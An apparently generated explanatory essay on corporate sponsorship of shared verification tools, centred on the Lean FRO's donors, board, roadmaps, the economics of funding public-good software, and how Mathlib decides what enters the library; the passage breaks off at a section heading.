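# Corporate sponsorship of shared verification tools and who decides their priorities

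## What shared verification tools are, who pays for them and how payment can steer them

Shared verification tools are programs and libraries that many organisations use to check that a proof, a piece of software or an AI system is correct. They include proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), libraries of machine-checked mathematics such as Mathlib, the verified operating-system kernel seL4, and test suites for AI models. Most are free to use. A fairly small number of donors, companies and public bodies pay the people who build them, and these funders' priorities do not always match what other users need. An AI assurance tool is software, a benchmark or a proof library that a company uses to support a claim that its AI system is safe or correct. Such differences matter more for these tools because the people who have to believe the claim usually did not help pay for them.

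### Proofs, kernels and libraries

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs that the computer checks step by step. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has gone through an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, but there are far too many steps. Here is a complete proof in Lean, the proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013:

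```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The part between the colon and the `:=` is the statement. The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which amounts to claiming that both sides work out to the same thing. To test that claim Lean needs only its definitions. It builds the natural numbers from 0 and a successor operation (1 is succ(0), 2 is succ(1), and so on), and it defines addition by two rules: n + 0 = n, and n + succ(m) = succ(n + m). So 2 + 2 is 2 + succ(1), which is succ(2 + 1), which is succ(succ(2 + 0)), which is succ(succ(2)), which is 4. Change the 4 to a 5 and Lean rejects the line. (In practice Lean hands arithmetic on plain numerals to a fast big-number library, which is one more piece of code that has to be right.)

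Lean's kernel is the part that accepts or rejects proofs. De Moura puts it at about 8,000 lines of C++ in the slides of a January 2026 talk (de Moura (2026), in *The State of Lean*). Everything else in the system, including the editor, the automation and any AI model writing the proofs, only produces candidates for the kernel to check, so a false theorem can pass only if the kernel itself has an error. An error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false is called a soundness bug. One is enough to make any statement provable, since in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. In July 2026 the Lean kernel accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and in many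 others (Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*). The usual precaution is an independent checker, a separately written program that rechecks proofs the first one accepted.

No kernel can tell whether the statement is the one you meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a nice example: a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, saying that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean compiles it happily. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 refutes it. Nobody could prove this statement in a sound system, but other slips produce statements that are true, provable and beside the point. The post also counts around 38 papers, out of 290 that OpenAI released with Lean code, in which the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI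 never said that it did.)

A formal library such as Mathlib is a large collection of definitions and proved theorems that everyone else imports. Experts have read its definitions, so if the notions in your theorem are already in Mathlib, a reader can check the statement in a minute. If they are not, somebody has to read your definitions too. The AI company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. Trust in a Lean proof therefore depends on both the kernel and the library, which are shared and need people to maintain them.

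Two proofs released on 23 November 2026 showed how much now depends on these tools. Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The conjecture, which Leslie Valiant made in 1979, concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, a polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant; Valiant conjectured that no polynomial number is enough for the permanent. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations and OpenAI's gives exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), where Ω means "at least some constant times". A polynomial n^k equals exp(k log n), and log n raised to any power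 above 1 eventually exceeds k log n, so both bounds prove the conjecture. Both proofs came with Lean versions, which Aaronson thinks certify them well beyond what a journal would normally ask. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, also described both proofs as Lean-verified.

Two companies in fierce competition thus sent their results to the same checker, which neither of them owns. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that two rival efforts on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow had already relied on it in September. A private checker would have been little use to either company here, because the point of a certificate is that even a rival's supporters accept it.

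### Why anyone pays for a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. A free proof assistant meets both conditions, which makes it easy to share but hard to finance. Suppose a checker costs $6 million a year to maintain and ten companies each gain $2 million a year from it. Their combined gain of $20 million far exceeds the cost, but no company will pay $6 million for a benefit of $2 million, and each is best off if the other nine pay. Now suppose one of the ten gains $8 million instead. That company will pay the full cost for its own benefit, and the other nine will use the checker for free. The tool survives, but its only payer is also its least typical user, which matters if the payer has any say in how the tool develops.

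The standard account of why companies pay is Lerner and Tirole (2000), *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, which draws on case studies of three free programs (the Apache web server, the Perl programming language and the mail program Sendmail). They argue that companies pay when a free program raises demand for something they sell. Red Hat sold support for the free operating system Linux, so it earned more if Linux did well. Intel would profit if a free operating system displaced Windows, because buyers would have more reason to buy its chips. Staff who work on a free program also bring knowledge of it back to their employer. But a company captures only part of the benefit it pays for, so Lerner and Tirole expect such subsidies to stay limited unless the beneficiaries form a consortium and share the cost. They also cite a 1999 model by Johnson in which adding potential developers need not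 make a program more likely to be written, since each developer has more people to wait for.

Lean's corporate donors fit this pattern rather well. The Lean FRO, the non-profit team that develops Lean, lists a February 2026 donation from Harmonic, a start-up whose product Aristotle works through Lean. It also lists the largest single donation in its history, made in July 2026 by Amazon, whose cloud business has used Lean to verify parts of its access-control and privacy software. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the funders named on the same page. The list isn't exhaustive, so it doesn't establish that either company is a free rider, but heavy use and heavy payment clearly don't have to go together.

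Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, quoted in Willison (2025), estimate the supply-side value of widely used open source software (roughly, what it would cost to write it all again once) at $4.15 billion and its demand-side value at $8.8 trillion, a ratio of over 2,000 to 1. They find that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now if none of it existed. The larger figure should be taken with some care because it assumes that every company would replace the software for itself, when companies would presumably share replacements or buy them from a vendor. The smaller figure is more relevant here because it shows that rebuilding everything once would be cheap by the standards of the industry that depends on it, so a single rich company can easily become a very important payer.

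The money takes several forms:

- A donation to a focused research organisation (FRO): donors finance a time-limited non-profit team that builds a research tool or dataset which neither universities nor companies would build alone.
- A membership foundation: companies pay annual fees to a non-profit, usually with board seats tied to the fee level.
- A consortium: a group of organisations that use one particular tool agree to share its cost and some say over its direction.
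- A public institute: a state-funded research body employs the developers as part of its ordinary work.
- Lent staff: a company keeps engineers on its own payroll and lets them work on the shared tool.

These can be combined. In the late 1990s, the company Sendmail, Inc. paid two engineers to work almost full time on the free mail program of the same name, which a non-profit consortium ran. Many projects can't hold money in their own name, so they rely on a fiscal host, a non-profit that legally holds the funds and employs the staff.

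### Six ways a payer can steer

A payer can influence a shared tool by restricting how a gift is used, sitting on a board, employing maintainers, buying support, being the user whose complaints the developers hear, or threatening to leave or fork the tool. Some of these methods leave almost no written record.

A restricted gift is money that the recipient may spend only on a purpose agreed with the donor. In July 2025, for example, the financier Alex Gerko gave the Lean FRO $5 million for a three-year programme on Lean's user interface, with a team of one principal and four senior engineers. The programme then got its own page in the 2026 plans that de Moura presented in *The State of Lean*. The arrangement is open, and anyone can see what the money bought. A board seat influences the code less directly. Boards approve budgets, hire directors and decide which projects a foundation takes on,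 so a board member can stop an idea before it becomes a public proposal.

Employing a maintainer gives a company much more direct influence over the code. Maintainers have merge rights, the power to accept or refuse changes to a project's official version. How much the employer gains depends on the project's voting rule. According to Lerner and Tirole, Apache required at least three yes votes from the governing group, and no vetoes, for a significant change. Under a rule like that, a company with one employee in the group can block any significant change, but it needs three to pass one on its own, and any member it doesn't employ can still veto it. Employees may not vote as their employer would like, because many maintainers got their merge rights before they got the job, and care about their standing with the other contributors.

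The most ordinary way for a company to steer a tool is to buy support. When a company with a support contract reports a fault, somebody fixes it that week. If the same few engineers also do general development, that work waits, even though nobody decided on priorities in a meeting.

Users can also influence a tool's priorities without paying, by running into problems that the developers can't ignore. Mathlib is an example in de Moura's slides. He reports speed gains measured on building Mathlib, and says one fault in the language must be fixed because it hurts Mathlib's performance. An AI company that generates millions of lines of Lean will be the first to hit the next set of limits, so its bug reports will probably get much more attention than those of a mathematician with an old laptop, whether or not the company donates.

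A sponsor can also threaten to fork a project, which means copying its code and developing a competing version. Apache began roughly this way in 1995, when a group of web administrators, tired of getting no response from the University of Illinois team whose server software they used, collected their own fixes and released the result. Berkeley Unix and Sendmail split too. The threat is weaker for a proof assistant than for a web server, because the library has to work with the new version. Mathlib's move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, with the whole community willing, took about two years, from the creation of the new repository in May 2021 to the end of the port in July 2023, according to the Lean FRO's timeline. A hostile fork would have to keep up with Mathlib or do without it. AI may well make porting much easier, in which case this protection will weaken. For now, a sponsor's more believable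 threat is to stop paying, and it doesn't need to state that threat, because a team with eighteen months of money in the bank can guess what its largest donor would like.

### Neutral agenda, neutral verdict

A verification tool can be neutral in two ways, and in practice it can have one kind of neutrality without the other. It has neutrality of agenda when the choice of what to build does not favour those who pay, and neutrality of verdict when its results do not depend on who paid for it or who is being tested.

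Suppose a chip maker becomes the main sponsor of a proof assistant, and for three years nearly all new work goes into automating reasoning about circuits, with nothing for number theorists. The sponsor's money has shaped the agenda, but the kernel still checks everyone's proofs by the same rules and would reject a false theorem from the sponsor. Now suppose an independent committee chooses the subjects for an AI test suite without considering the sponsors, but one sponsor sees the questions six months before its competitors. The agenda is neutral, but the results are biased, because the same model would score differently if another company had submitted it. This second failure is worse for anyone who has to rely on the results, because users can see the gaps left by a biased agenda but can't tell a biased result from a fair one by looking at it.

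Proof checking has an unusual advantage here because outsiders can repeat it. When Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November 2026, volunteers started checking it at once. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several checkers in different programming languages had accepted an exported copy of the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) of MIT logged a run over all 175,187 modules and put the log online so that others could compare their results. These checks don't require anyone to trust the Lean FRO or its donors, and Lean [comes with the tools](#) to run them.

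Since version 4.35, Lean has come with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

Not everyone can repeat a check, because it takes hardware and AI-written proofs are enormous. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines and asked the mathematician who writes the Xena blog to take a look, his machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The loan doesn't make the verdict wrong, but Anthropic supplied the equipment for a test of its own work, and people would object to that in most other settings.

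The agenda can also affect verdicts more slowly, when necessary work goes unfunded. If nobody wants to pay for writing independent checkers and hunting for soundness bugs, that work doesn't get done, and verdicts become less reliable for everyone, including sponsors. The verdicts are still neutral in the sense defined above, but that only slightly makes up for the lost reliability.

### A gift for five engineers

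The influence of restricted gifts is harder to measure than it looks. Their purpose is in writing, but a gift for one purpose can free other money for a different one.

Suppose a non-profit pays 20 engineers from unrestricted funds. A donor gives it enough to hire five more for three years, on condition that they build an editor that runs in a web browser. At an assumed $300,000 per engineer per year, the gift comes to $4.5 million. The gift's effect depends on the project's roadmap, the published plan of what its staff will work on, as it stood before the gift. The organisation may have already assigned five of its 20 engineers to the editor, or it may have had no plans for one.

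| Before the gift | Engineers on the editor, without gift | With gift | Engineers on everything else, without gift | With gift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editor already planned | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Editor not planned | 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 |

If the organisation had already planned to put five engineers on the editor, the new hires do that work and the original five move to whatever the organisation prefers, say the kernel. The editor gains no engineers and other work gains five, so the restricted gift has the same effect as an unrestricted one. If the organisation had no such plan, all five extra engineers go to the editor and the donor has changed the organisation's direction. More generally, if a gift pays for g engineers on a task to which the organisation would have assigned p of its own, the task gains g − p engineers (or none, if p is larger than g) and other work gains the rest.

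In both rows of the table, the organisation has five people on the editor and 20 on everything else once it receives the gift. An outsider therefore can't tell from the staff list or the accounts whether the donor changed the agenda. The only way to find out is to check the roadmap from before the gift, and even that is unreliable if the organisation wrote it with the donor's preferences in mind.

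After three years the gift ends, and so do the five posts it funded, but the editor still needs maintenance because browsers change, users report faults and Lean itself is updated. Suppose this takes two engineers, at $600,000 a year. If the organisation had never planned an editor, it now has 18 people for its own priorities instead of 20, and after seven and a half years the upkeep will have cost as much as the gift. If it had planned the editor, it would have had to maintain it anyway, and the gift adds only the upkeep of whatever the five freed engineers built in the meantime. That could also take two engineers, but the organisation chose the work. It could have chosen something that needs little maintenance, or spent the time fixing old faults and ended up with less upkeep than before.

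Volunteers are unlikely to take over the maintenance. Lerner and Tirole expect them to prefer work that other programmers will notice and to neglect documentation, user interfaces and compatibility with older versions, which make up most of the work of maintaining an editor. Unrestricted money therefore has to cover that work, and the donor's choice keeps using part of the budget long after the donor has stopped paying.

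## The Lean Focused Research Organization: its donors and its roadmap

The editor in that example is close to a real case. The Lean FRO used Alex Gerko's money to hire a team of five to work on Lean's interface. It also publishes a roadmap for each period of its work, with four since 2023, so anyone can look up what it had planned before a gift arrived. Its first donors were philanthropists and their foundations, but the largest single gift has since come from Amazon, which also employs Lean's chief architect.

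### How the organisation works

A focused research organisation (FRO) is meant to disband after a few years, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Convergent Research* (2023). Adam Marblestone, who set out the idea with colleagues in 2022, co-founded and runs Convergent Research, the non-profit that hosts the Lean FRO. Joachim Breitner, an engineer on the Lean team, compares an FRO to a start-up with few people, little overhead and a few years of funding.

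A focused research organization suits work such as improving error messages. A researcher gets little credit for a clearer message, and a company can't sell one when the software is free, but confusing messages drive people away from a proof assistant. The Lean FRO put "paper cuts", its name for small but painful faults, at the top of its list for the first year. In January 2026 de Moura announced on a slide that one unhelpful clause in an error message "is gone forever".

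The Lean FRO runs for five years, from summer 2023 to August 2028. A time limit suits a dataset better than a proof assistant, because somebody has to maintain Lean for as long as people rely on proofs written in it. The plan Sloan funded therefore ends with a permanent Lean Foundation taking over.

A November 2025 copy of the Lean FRO's website listed three directors: Marblestone, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, and de Moura, whose affiliation it gave as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The strategic advisory board had five members: Simone Severini of AWS, de Moura, Lars Bergstrom of Google, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, and Corinna Calhoun of the FRO itself. (Kontorovich was still an adviser in June 2026, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).) Going by these affiliations, none of the outside donors of the time had an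 employee on either board. Amazon, which was not yet a donor, employed one of the three directors and two of the five advisers.

The Lean FRO describes de Moura as its chief architect and co-founder, and as a senior principal applied scientist in the Automated Reasoning Group at AWS. He still writes code, and he and his colleague Kim Morrison built `grind`, the main piece of proof automation that the FRO released in August 2025. De Moura created Lean while he worked at Microsoft Research, so his authority over its design doesn't come from Amazon. Still, employing the head of a shared project is much like lending it staff, and the head is the most useful position for a company to fill.

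### Donations and their terms

| Date | Donor | Sum | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | $1,967,868 | Developing open-source proof-assistant software |
| 2023 | Simons Foundation International | None given | General support |
| 2023 | Richard Merkin | None given | General support |
| By mid-2024 | Founders Pledge | None given | General support |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | $5 million | Natural-language features and a better link between formal and informal mathematics |
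| February 2026 | Harmonic | $300,000 | Lean's main systems, wider access and long-term sustainability |
| July 2026 | Amazon | None given, but the largest so far | Long-term support for Lean's development |
| By October 2026 | Beneficial AI Foundation | None given | None given |

Sloan made its grant to Convergent Research, with Marblestone as the named investigator. The Lean FRO's review of its first year lists the other early donors in its acknowledgements, but not the amounts they gave. Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, announced his gift to the Lean FRO together with another $5 million for Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* describes the purposes of both gifts. The title of Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* suggests that the company intends to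 give again.

Amazon announced its gift as "substantial, long-term financial support" but did not disclose the amount or any conditions. Its staff didn't disclose them either when they spoke to Computer Weekly that month for *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*. If Amazon's gift is the largest single donation in the FRO's history, it must exceed Gerko's $5 million. There is no obvious maximum, and "long-term" could mean three years or ten.

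The FRO's public acknowledgements don't show any further gift from Gerko's firm. In October 2026, the Lean FRO thanked Gerko personally in the sponsor list on the project's home page, *Lean Programming Language*, but the list had no separate entry for XTX Markets. It had new entries for Amazon's automated reasoning group, Harmonic and the Beneficial AI Foundation.

The published sums add up to about $7.3 million. In December 2025 de Moura put the FRO's size at 19 people. At the $300,000 per engineer per year assumed in the earlier example, that team costs $5.7 million a year, so the published money would last about 15 months. The cost per person could be half that, since the staff live all over the world, and the money would then last two and a half years. The FRO has run for more than three years, though with a smaller team at first, and Gerko's money has to last until 2028. Most of its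 income has therefore probably come from gifts of unknown size. This limits what anyone can conclude about donors' influence, because a list of logos doesn't show whether a donor covers a twentieth of the budget or half of it.

### What changed between the four roadmaps

The roadmap matters more for Lean than for many free programs because volunteers can't easily do the central work. In its first roadmap, the FRO marked several components as a poor match for outside contributors, including parts of the kernel and of the elaborator (which translates what users write into terms the kernel can check). Outsiders do sometimes make major improvements. One release in 2025 cut the work needed to build Mathlib by 9.7%, and de Moura credits 8.1 points of that to a single change by an outsider, Jovan Gerbscheid. But a deep change to the compiler usually won't happen unless the staff plan it.

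| Subject | Year 1 (from August 2023) | Year 2 (from August 2024) | Year 3 (from August 2025) | Year 4, Part 1 (September 2026 to February 2027) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing tools and interface | Verso, a tool for documents that contain Lean code; better editor support | All documentation to use Verso | Web platform, language for scientific papers, games | Turn the prototypes into dependable tools |
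| Mathlib | Warnings when a change to Lean would break it | Staff time for its maintainers; room to grow to 10 million lines | Help with clearing up old problems | More speed |
| Company build systems | Absent | Support for systems such as Google's Bazel and AWS's Brazil | Absent | Absent |
| Software verification | One of several fields to serve | Faster automation for it | Industrial-scale automation, public case studies | Complete the main verification tools |
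| AI | Data extraction; a way for AI programs to use Lean | Chat assistant; datasets for Mistral and others | No section of its own | Tools for AI agents; Tau Ceti, Hex and Palomar |
| Code formatter | Planned | Absent | Due by July 2026 | Still to come |
| Debugger | Planned for Year 2 or 3 | Absent | Absent | Rejected |
| Becoming a foundation | Promised | Promised | Absent | Absent |

The Year 1 plan was mostly for people who were learning Lean or struggling with it. The FRO chose five measures of progress, none of which had much to do with companies: monthly users, university courses, packages, the time Lean takes to check a million lines, and an "overhead factor", which is the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in ordinary prose. The overhead factor was often above 20, and the FRO hoped to reduce it to 5. After a year the FRO reported growth of 49% in users, 372% in packages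 and 89% in courses, and it dropped the overhead factor because nobody could calculate it reliably.

The needs of users who paid nothing led to the biggest change in the second year. In its Year 2 roadmap, the Lean FRO gave Mathlib its own section and promised to lend staff to work on the maintainers' priorities and to provide "critical support" for a volunteer-driven project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Several donors may well have liked this, since Sloan and Simons both support mathematics. But the FRO's own explanation, in its review of Year 1, is that Mathlib had run into repeated slowdowns and a backlog of old problems, which led the FRO to change Lean's architecture and assign more experts to the library.

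Below, a link between a roadmap item and a donor counts as documented if the donor or the FRO has connected the two in writing. Without such a statement, the link counts as plausible if the dates and the donor's interests fit, and unsupported otherwise.

### Interface work and the Gerko gift

Only the interface programme has a documented link to a donor's money. The Lean FRO's Year 3 roadmap began in August 2025, a month after Gerko's gift was announced, and included a new multi-year initiative on "literate programming" and the user interface. Literate programming combines explanation and code in one file, which produces both a readable paper and a proof that Lean can check. That October, in *Report from the FRO*, Breitner (2025) told a workshop that the gift had brought a new team for tooling and user experience, led by Jason Reed.

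The older roadmaps partly show how much of this the FRO would have done anyway. David Thrane Christiansen had been building Verso at the FRO since the first year, and the Year 1 plan included research papers and textbooks among the documents Verso should handle. The web platform, the special language for scientific papers and the framework for educational games are not in the plans for Years 1 and 2. The gift therefore added people to an existing project and added several projects that the FRO had not announced.

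Users did want some of this. In *Discussion*, a thread Rothgang (2025) opened about the Year 3 roadmap in the Lean community's chat, one user asked whether the new format could produce blueprints, the maps of a large formalisation project that show which theorems depend on which. "Yes, absolutely!" Breitner replied. The opening section of the Lean FRO's Year 4 roadmap includes the result, Verso Blueprints, along with the Workbench, a version of Lean that runs in a web browser without installation and that outside users are now testing. A donor clearly steered the agenda here, but towards something that mathematicians with no money to offer had also asked for.

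### Features for companies

A build system decides which files to compile and in what order. In its Year 2 plan, the FRO promised an interface for private build systems and named Google's Bazel and AWS's Brazil as examples. It also promised a way for companies to run private package registries. These are the clearest cases of work for large companies in any of the roadmaps, since university mathematicians have no use for AWS's build system.

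But neither Google nor Amazon appeared among the FRO's donors in 2024, and Amazon's gift came two years later. There is therefore no evidence linking the item to a donation, though it is plausible that the companies influenced the list as users and advisers. AWS was already using Lean to verify Cedar, its language for access rules, and both companies had people on the advisory board by November 2025. If the two companies did get the item onto the list, they did so without a donation, so a rule about donations would not have covered it.

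The same applies to AI companies. The Year 2 plan included Lean datasets for Mistral, a French AI company that isn't on the sponsor list. Harmonic received support from the FRO in Year 1 and made its first donation about two years later. It seems simpler to suppose that the FRO helps companies doing serious work in Lean, and that some of them eventually donate, than to see the support as a way of recruiting a donor.

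Software verification, which means proving that a program does what its specification requires, is harder to trace. It was among the FRO's fields from the beginning, but it has taken up more of the plan each year. In Year 3 the FRO wanted a simplifier that worked at industrial scale, and it promised public case studies of real software and hardware. When a user offered his own verified program as a case study, Breitner answered that the team had "specific projects in mind". By January 2026 de Moura gave the goal in his slides of making Lean "the best platform for verified software". Amazon gains from this more than most. It has used Lean to verify the compiler for its AI chips, the repair protocol of its Aurora database, and the language in which customers set limits on what their AI agents may do.

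The dates suggest that the gift didn't cause the shift, since nearly all the verification tools in the Year 4 plan come from before July 2026. The new notation for writing verifiable programs was already in the Year 3 plan. SymM, a framework for building fast verification tools, began at a hackathon called Lean@Google in December 2025, according to the FRO's timeline, and Google is not a listed donor. The FRO also plans for SymM to support Aeneas, the toolchain with which Microsoft verifies its cryptographic code. A donor that controlled the agenda would be unlikely to spend its money on that. A slower influence through de Moura is still plausible, because he spends part of his working life among colleagues with verification problems. Yet he worked on automated reasoning at SRI International and Microsoft Research before Lean existed, so he might well have taken Lean in this direction under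 any employer.

The agent tooling item has the most suggestive wording. The FRO is turning `lean-beam`, the program through which AI agents interact with Lean, from a preview into a finished product, and says in its Year 4 roadmap that "customers have told us directly that agent tooling should ship with Lean". "Customers" is an unusual word for the users of free software made by a charity, though De Moura has said that the team runs the FRO as a start-up, which may explain it. The FRO reports the request but doesn't identify the customers. Amazon, which sells tools for AI agents, is a plausible candidate, and so is Harmonic. Any company that generates Lean proofs with AI would ask for the same thing, whether or not it had donated, so the item is evidence that the FRO listens to heavy users, but it is little evidence of whether donations affect its priorities.

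### The debugger and three AI projects

A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program and look inside it. In Year 1 the FRO called this a commonly requested feature and planned to start on it in Year 2 or 3, once it had a new code generator. The new code generator arrived in 2025, but the debugger dropped out of the plan. Eric Rodriguez, a user discussing the Year 3 roadmap, was sad to see it go and said that the alternative, having the program print messages as it runs, isn't much fun. In Year 4 the FRO ruled out a debugger, arguing that AI agents are already very good at finding bugs and proposing fixes, so building one would spend scarce compiler engineers' time on "a capability that matters less every month".

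There is no evidence linking this decision to any donor. Amazon might even have wanted a debugger, since it runs Lean programs as well as writing proofs. Its Cedar team continuously tests production code against a model written in Lean. The FRO also had a decent reason for the decision, given how fast AI agents have improved. But a student without access to a strong model still has to debug by printing messages, while a company with good agents loses nothing. Users had no vote. When one of them asked where to suggest features for proof automation, Kyle Miller of the FRO told him that the staff pay attention to the community chat. That seems to be true, but it doesn't give users the right to decide.

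None of the three AI projects was in the published plans. The FRO launched Tau Ceti and Hex in July 2026, the last month covered by its Year 3 roadmap, which mentions neither. Kim Morrison launched Palomar in August.

Tau Ceti is a collection of mathematics that AI agents write in Lean, building on Mathlib. Mathematicians choose the targets, which currently include universal covers and partial differential equations. Agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every proposed addition against published criteria before it is accepted. Hex is a family of programs for computer algebra. People write the specifications, and agents write both the code and the proofs that the code meets them. The FRO describes the results as already competitive with the best unverified software. Palomar is a public registry of results proved in Lean. It takes a fixed version of the source files, checks the proofs,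 and publishes the exact statement of each result, the libraries it depends on, and the reviewers' comments. This makes it easier to check whether a proof establishes the theorem it is claimed to prove.

The only connection between Amazon's gift and the first two launches is that Amazon announced it in the same month, and computer algebra and universal covers are not what a cloud company would ask for first. Palomar is most useful to people who have to read large AI-written proofs and to the companies that publish them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which aren't listed donors. The idea for Palomar more likely came from the FRO's staff. Morrison had led its work on machine learning since the first year, and by 2026 AI was producing formal mathematics faster than volunteers could sort through it. When the FRO switched to six-month roadmaps that August, it explained that the field was changing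 too quickly for a plan a year ahead. That is reasonable, but a shorter plan gives outsiders less of a baseline for judging the effect of the next gift.

### Why Amazon wants Lean outside Amazon

Amazon could probably have brought Lean in-house, since it already employed Lean's creator. In Amazon's announcement, Byron Cook and Shawn Bice, who work on automated reasoning and AI at AWS, give two reasons for not doing so. First, when Amazon claims to have proved something about a product, the customer, auditor or regulator also has to trust the proof tool, which is easier if they can inspect it themselves. Second, Lean becomes more useful to Amazon as more people outside the company write libraries and tools for it. De Moura makes a similar point in the Computer Weekly interview, where he argues that an independent non-profit makes sure the community keeps growing.

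The argument from inspection doesn't by itself require a non-profit, since Amazon's own Cedar is open source and anyone can read its proofs. An independent organization helps later, when somebody has to decide which changes enter the official version and which users' problems to address first. Google and Microsoft would have good reason to hesitate before building on a checker that Amazon ran, and without them the community would be smaller. The two reasons therefore make a stronger case when combined.

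Cook and Bice also call Lean a "community-governed" tool, which overstates the community's role. The community contributes code and reports problems, but a three-person board governs the FRO, and one of its members works for Amazon.

The worry is that Amazon, the FRO's largest donor, employs its chief architect, de Moura, who is also a director, and sells products whose safety claims rest on Lean. In the Computer Weekly interview, de Moura appears as an AWS employee and explains why the organisation he leads must be independent of AWS. He may be right, but his job makes him an awkward person to vouch for it. This could affect the agenda without anyone behaving badly. If the FRO had one free compiler engineer and requests from Amazon's chip team and a university course, de Moura would understand Amazon's request better because he works with people who have such problems. He would also know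 that the donor would notice his decision, while the university teacher's request would be just a message in a chat.

Part of the reply to concerns about donor influence is that they don't apply to Lean's verdicts on proofs. Donors may have a stake in the products or AI companies whose proofs the kernel checks, but outsiders can recheck those proofs with other kernels, and Amazon would damage its own claims if customers came to suspect that it could influence the result. This argument is strong for the kernel but much weaker for the roadmap, because customers would trust proofs just as much if Amazon's problems moved up the queue by a few months.

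The roadmaps give a better reason to doubt that Amazon's gift set the FRO's agenda. The FRO was planning work for industry before Amazon gave anything, and some of what it built helps Amazon's competitors. In the first roadmap after the gift, the interface work that Gerko paid for comes first, and three AI projects have no obvious use for a cloud company. But this roadmap came out only a month after the gift, so it can't show much about the gift's effects. The earlier roadmaps show only that the donation didn't start the FRO's planning for industry. They don't rule out Amazon's influence, since Amazon already employed the chief architect when the FRO wrote them.

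How much the gift matters depends on its size, which Amazon hasn't published. A gift of $6 million over five years would come to $1.2 million a year, about a fifth of the assumed payroll, and the FRO could survive losing it. A gift of $20 million over four years would pay for nearly nine engineers in ten, giving the staff a strong reason to consider Amazon's wishes. Both figures fit the announcement. The terms matter as well. The FRO could comfortably refuse a request if the gift were unrestricted and paid in advance, while annual instalments would give Amazon a regular occasion to reconsider its support.

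### The foundation planned for 2028

In its first two roadmaps, the FRO promised to move to a foundation like those of the programming language Rust and the operating system Linux. The Year 3 and Year 4 roadmaps omit this promise, but the FRO may still intend to keep it. De Moura's slides from December 2025, four months into Year 3, state that the organisation "must reach self-sustainability in August 2028 and become the Lean Foundation". The later roadmaps most likely omit the plan because they only list work for the next six or twelve months, and the deadline falls after that. The slides are the most recent public statement of the plan, and they leave out everything that would determine who has influence, such as the size of the board, who elects it, and whether companies can buy seats.

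The choice of model matters because the Rust and Linux foundations both get most of their money from companies' membership fees. The Lean FRO started with money from philanthropists, who don't sell anything that depends on Lean. If its successor needs close to $6 million every year, the organisations with the best reason to pay are those that use Lean commercially, and Amazon is the obvious first member. Mathematics departments would struggle to pay as much. De Moura's position would also need to be settled, since having a chief architect on one member's payroll is more of a problem in a foundation whose members are supposed to be equal than in a start-up he co-founded.

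Gerko's three-year programme ends at about the same time as the FRO. The new foundation will therefore take over maintaining the Workbench and the publishing tools before it has collected a full year of fees, and its members will decide whether to pay for two engineers for a browser version of Lean for mathematicians.

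## Mathlib and CSLib: who decides what enters a shared library

Mathlib's 28 maintainers, a group separate from the Lean FRO, decide what goes into the library, and a donation can't buy a place among them. Companies still affect the library, mostly through what they choose to prove with AI and how much machine-written code they leave for other people to sort out.

What enters a shared library matters because everyone else builds on it. Mathlib has about two million lines by more than 500 contributors, but it covers algebra much better than differential geometry, and the gaps change how people work. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes one such gap. The team needed integrals along paths in the complex plane, and on paper the exact path made no difference to the answer. But Mathlib's theorem for changing the path covered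 only rectangles, so the team chose rectangular paths and wrote its definitions around them.

### How a change gets in

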